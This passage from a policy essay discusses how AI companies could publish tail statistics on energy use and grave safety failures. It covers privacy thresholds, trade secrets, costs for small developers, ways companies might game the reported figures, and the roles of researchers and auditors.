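Separate rows can still hide how risks combine. The table doesn't show whether the 100 grave failures happened to some of the 200 most affected people or to 100 others. Anthropic's figures on irreversible and unsupervised tool calls also left out the overlap. Where two risks make each other worse, a company should also publish the number of cases that involve both.

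The template also needs a rule for changes in method. If a company adopts a better classifier, it should apply the old and new classifiers to the same week of data and publish both results.

Companies would have to plan which records to keep before they need the numbers. A company that deletes its safety labels after 30 days can't calculate a yearly share later. The European Commission's safety chapter gives a similar reason for keeping records before any serious incident occurs, because the relevant information is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten by the time a company learns of the incident.

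### Privacy in small groups

A table about the heaviest users describes fewer people than a median does, and some of them may be easy to recognize. In a service with 2,000 users, the top 0.1% is two people. A maximum, such as the longest conversation or the highest energy use, describes one person, so publishing maximums is a bad idea for privacy as well as for statistics.

The company could avoid most of this risk by publishing a percentile only if at least 100 accounts lie beyond it. A service with 10,000 users could then publish a 99th percentile, and one with 100,000 could publish a 99.9th. This rule is an aggregation minimum like the ones Anthropic uses, but it limits how far into the tail the table goes and still counts everyone in the total.

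Hiding a small number isn't enough if readers can calculate it from the other numbers. If the company reports 100 grave failures in total, with 62 in North America and 36 in Europe, and leaves the rest blank, anyone can subtract and get 2. The company would have to merge regions instead.

Yearly prevalence is harder to reconcile with privacy, because the company has to link sensitive labels to an account for a whole year. It could do this for a random 1% of accounts. In the example, that sample would contain 1.3 million accounts, about 2,600 of them affected, and the estimated share would have a typical relative error of about 2%. The other 99% of users would have no such record. Learning whether the same people are in trouble every week seems to justify keeping these records, but a leak could still expose the sampled users.

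### Trade secrets and attackers

Totals can be commercially sensitive. If a competitor knew how many messages a company handled and how much energy they took, it could estimate the company's costs. Ratios reveal much less. Without publishing any absolute figures, the company in the example could report that its 99th percentile is 100 times its median and that the top 1% of messages use 60% of the energy. OpenAI already publishes ratios of this kind for its business customers.

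But ratios alone don't show growth in the total, which readers need to judge the effect on power supplies or the number of people harmed. Developers could give regulators the totals in confidence, as they do for training energy under the EU Code. Another option is SB 53's approach to redactions. A developer may remove trade secrets or information that threatens public safety from its published documents, but it must describe and justify what it removed, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. The last row of the template could work the same way.

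The concern about attackers applies more to some rows than to others. The California Legislature kept incident reports out of public records partly because releasing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. A count of 100 grave failures among 2.5 billion responses doesn't help anyone cause another one, but a breakdown by subject might. If failures are rare overall but common for one type of weapon, attackers could learn from the breakdown where to try. Companies could publish the severity bands for all subjects together and show the breakdown only to people with a duty of confidentiality.

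### Cost for small developers

Current rules differ in how they treat small companies. The European Commission's Code allows exemptions from some reporting commitments for small and medium-sized enterprises. California and New York apply their heavier duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and both laws cover only models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. SB 243 has no size limit and applies to anyone who offers a companion chatbot to users in California.

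Both approaches make sense for what they cover. Few small companies can afford to train a model with dangerous capabilities, but a small company can cheaply build a companion app on somebody else's model, and that app could attract many vulnerable users.

Small developers have less to report, because a service with 1,000 users has too few to measure its tail well. It could still publish the unit, the total, the median, the mean and a list of exclusions with little more than a spreadsheet. For carbon and energy, the Green Software Foundation offers free software that calculates the figures for each request. A developer can then sort the figures and read off the percentiles with almost no extra work.

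Safety measures cost more because people have to read conversations and check the classifier's mistakes. Requiring this of every app would probably drive some small developers out of the market without producing useful statistics. A threshold based on users rather than revenue would fit the template better, because the number of users determines how many people could be harmed and how far into the tail the data reach.

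### How companies could game the numbers

Any fixed threshold gives companies a reason to stay just below it. If messages over 100 watt-hours attract criticism, a company could make its agent pause halfway through a long task and ask the user to type "continue". One message that used 150 watt-hours would become two that used 75 each. The company would have fewer messages above the threshold but use just as much electricity.

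Changing the unit can make the reported figures look even better. Suppose the company starts counting automatic suggestions as messages, adding 3 billion a week that use 0.01 watt-hours each. The median drops from 0.2 to 0.01 watt-hours and the mean drops by more than half, while total energy use rises by almost 1%. The company could truthfully announce a 95% reduction in energy per median message.

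A standard should insist most firmly on the total, at least in confidential reports, because a company can't use either trick to lower it. A standard should also fix units in advance and ask for several thresholds, since it's harder to stay below all of them. Gaming the severity bands is harder to prevent, because a company could relabel grave failures as serious ones, so someone outside the company would have to reread a sample.

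### How readers might misread the tail

Extreme figures make better headlines than medians. A newspaper could report that "an AI prompt uses 200 watt-hours" when only one in 1,000 does. Press coverage of Hausfather's estimate has already included mistakes of this kind.

Reporting the median in the same table helps readers avoid mistaking the tail for what is typical, though some will ignore it. But a median can lead readers to the opposite mistake of treating 0.2 watt-hours as a guide to total electricity use, and no one can correct that mistake if the tail is withheld.

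Misreading also affects companies' incentives, because a company that searches harder for failures finds more of them and can look worse than a careless competitor. In its safety chapter, the European Commission tries to address this by stating that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". That may ease legal worries more than it changes press coverage. If companies published how many responses they checked and what share of real cases their classifiers find, careful readers could at least tell a dangerous product from a thorough search.

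### Published tables, researchers and auditors

Published tables reach the most people and let readers compare companies over time. But they are the least detailed option, they cover only the questions their designers thought of, and readers have to trust the numbers.

Researchers with access to data can ask new questions, such as whether failures rise late at night or after a model update. The arrangement in Anthropic's 2026 pilot protects users, but it removes many of the rare cases that a study of the tail would need. A study that followed a random sample of accounts for a year would be more useful. The data would stay in the company's systems, and researchers would submit their calculations and receive only the results.

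Auditors could check a company's table against data that the public and most researchers can't see. They could recalculate the percentiles from the logs, reread a sample of failures to check the severity bands, and confirm that the rows the company left blank are as small as it says. This would address much of the concern about secrecy and attackers, because the public would learn whether the table was accurate while the sensitive details stayed confidential. Auditors' access to private conversations would still need strict limits, and most small developers couldn't afford an audit.

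Lawmakers have so far been reluctant to require audits. The final version of SB 243 dropped the audits in the earlier bill, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the RAISE Act lost its audit requirement too. A separate bill in the New York State Senate covers third-party verification for large AI developers. Each company would hire its own verifiers, who would check whether it follows its published safety framework. They would have a reason to check tail statistics only if the company had promised in that framework to report them.
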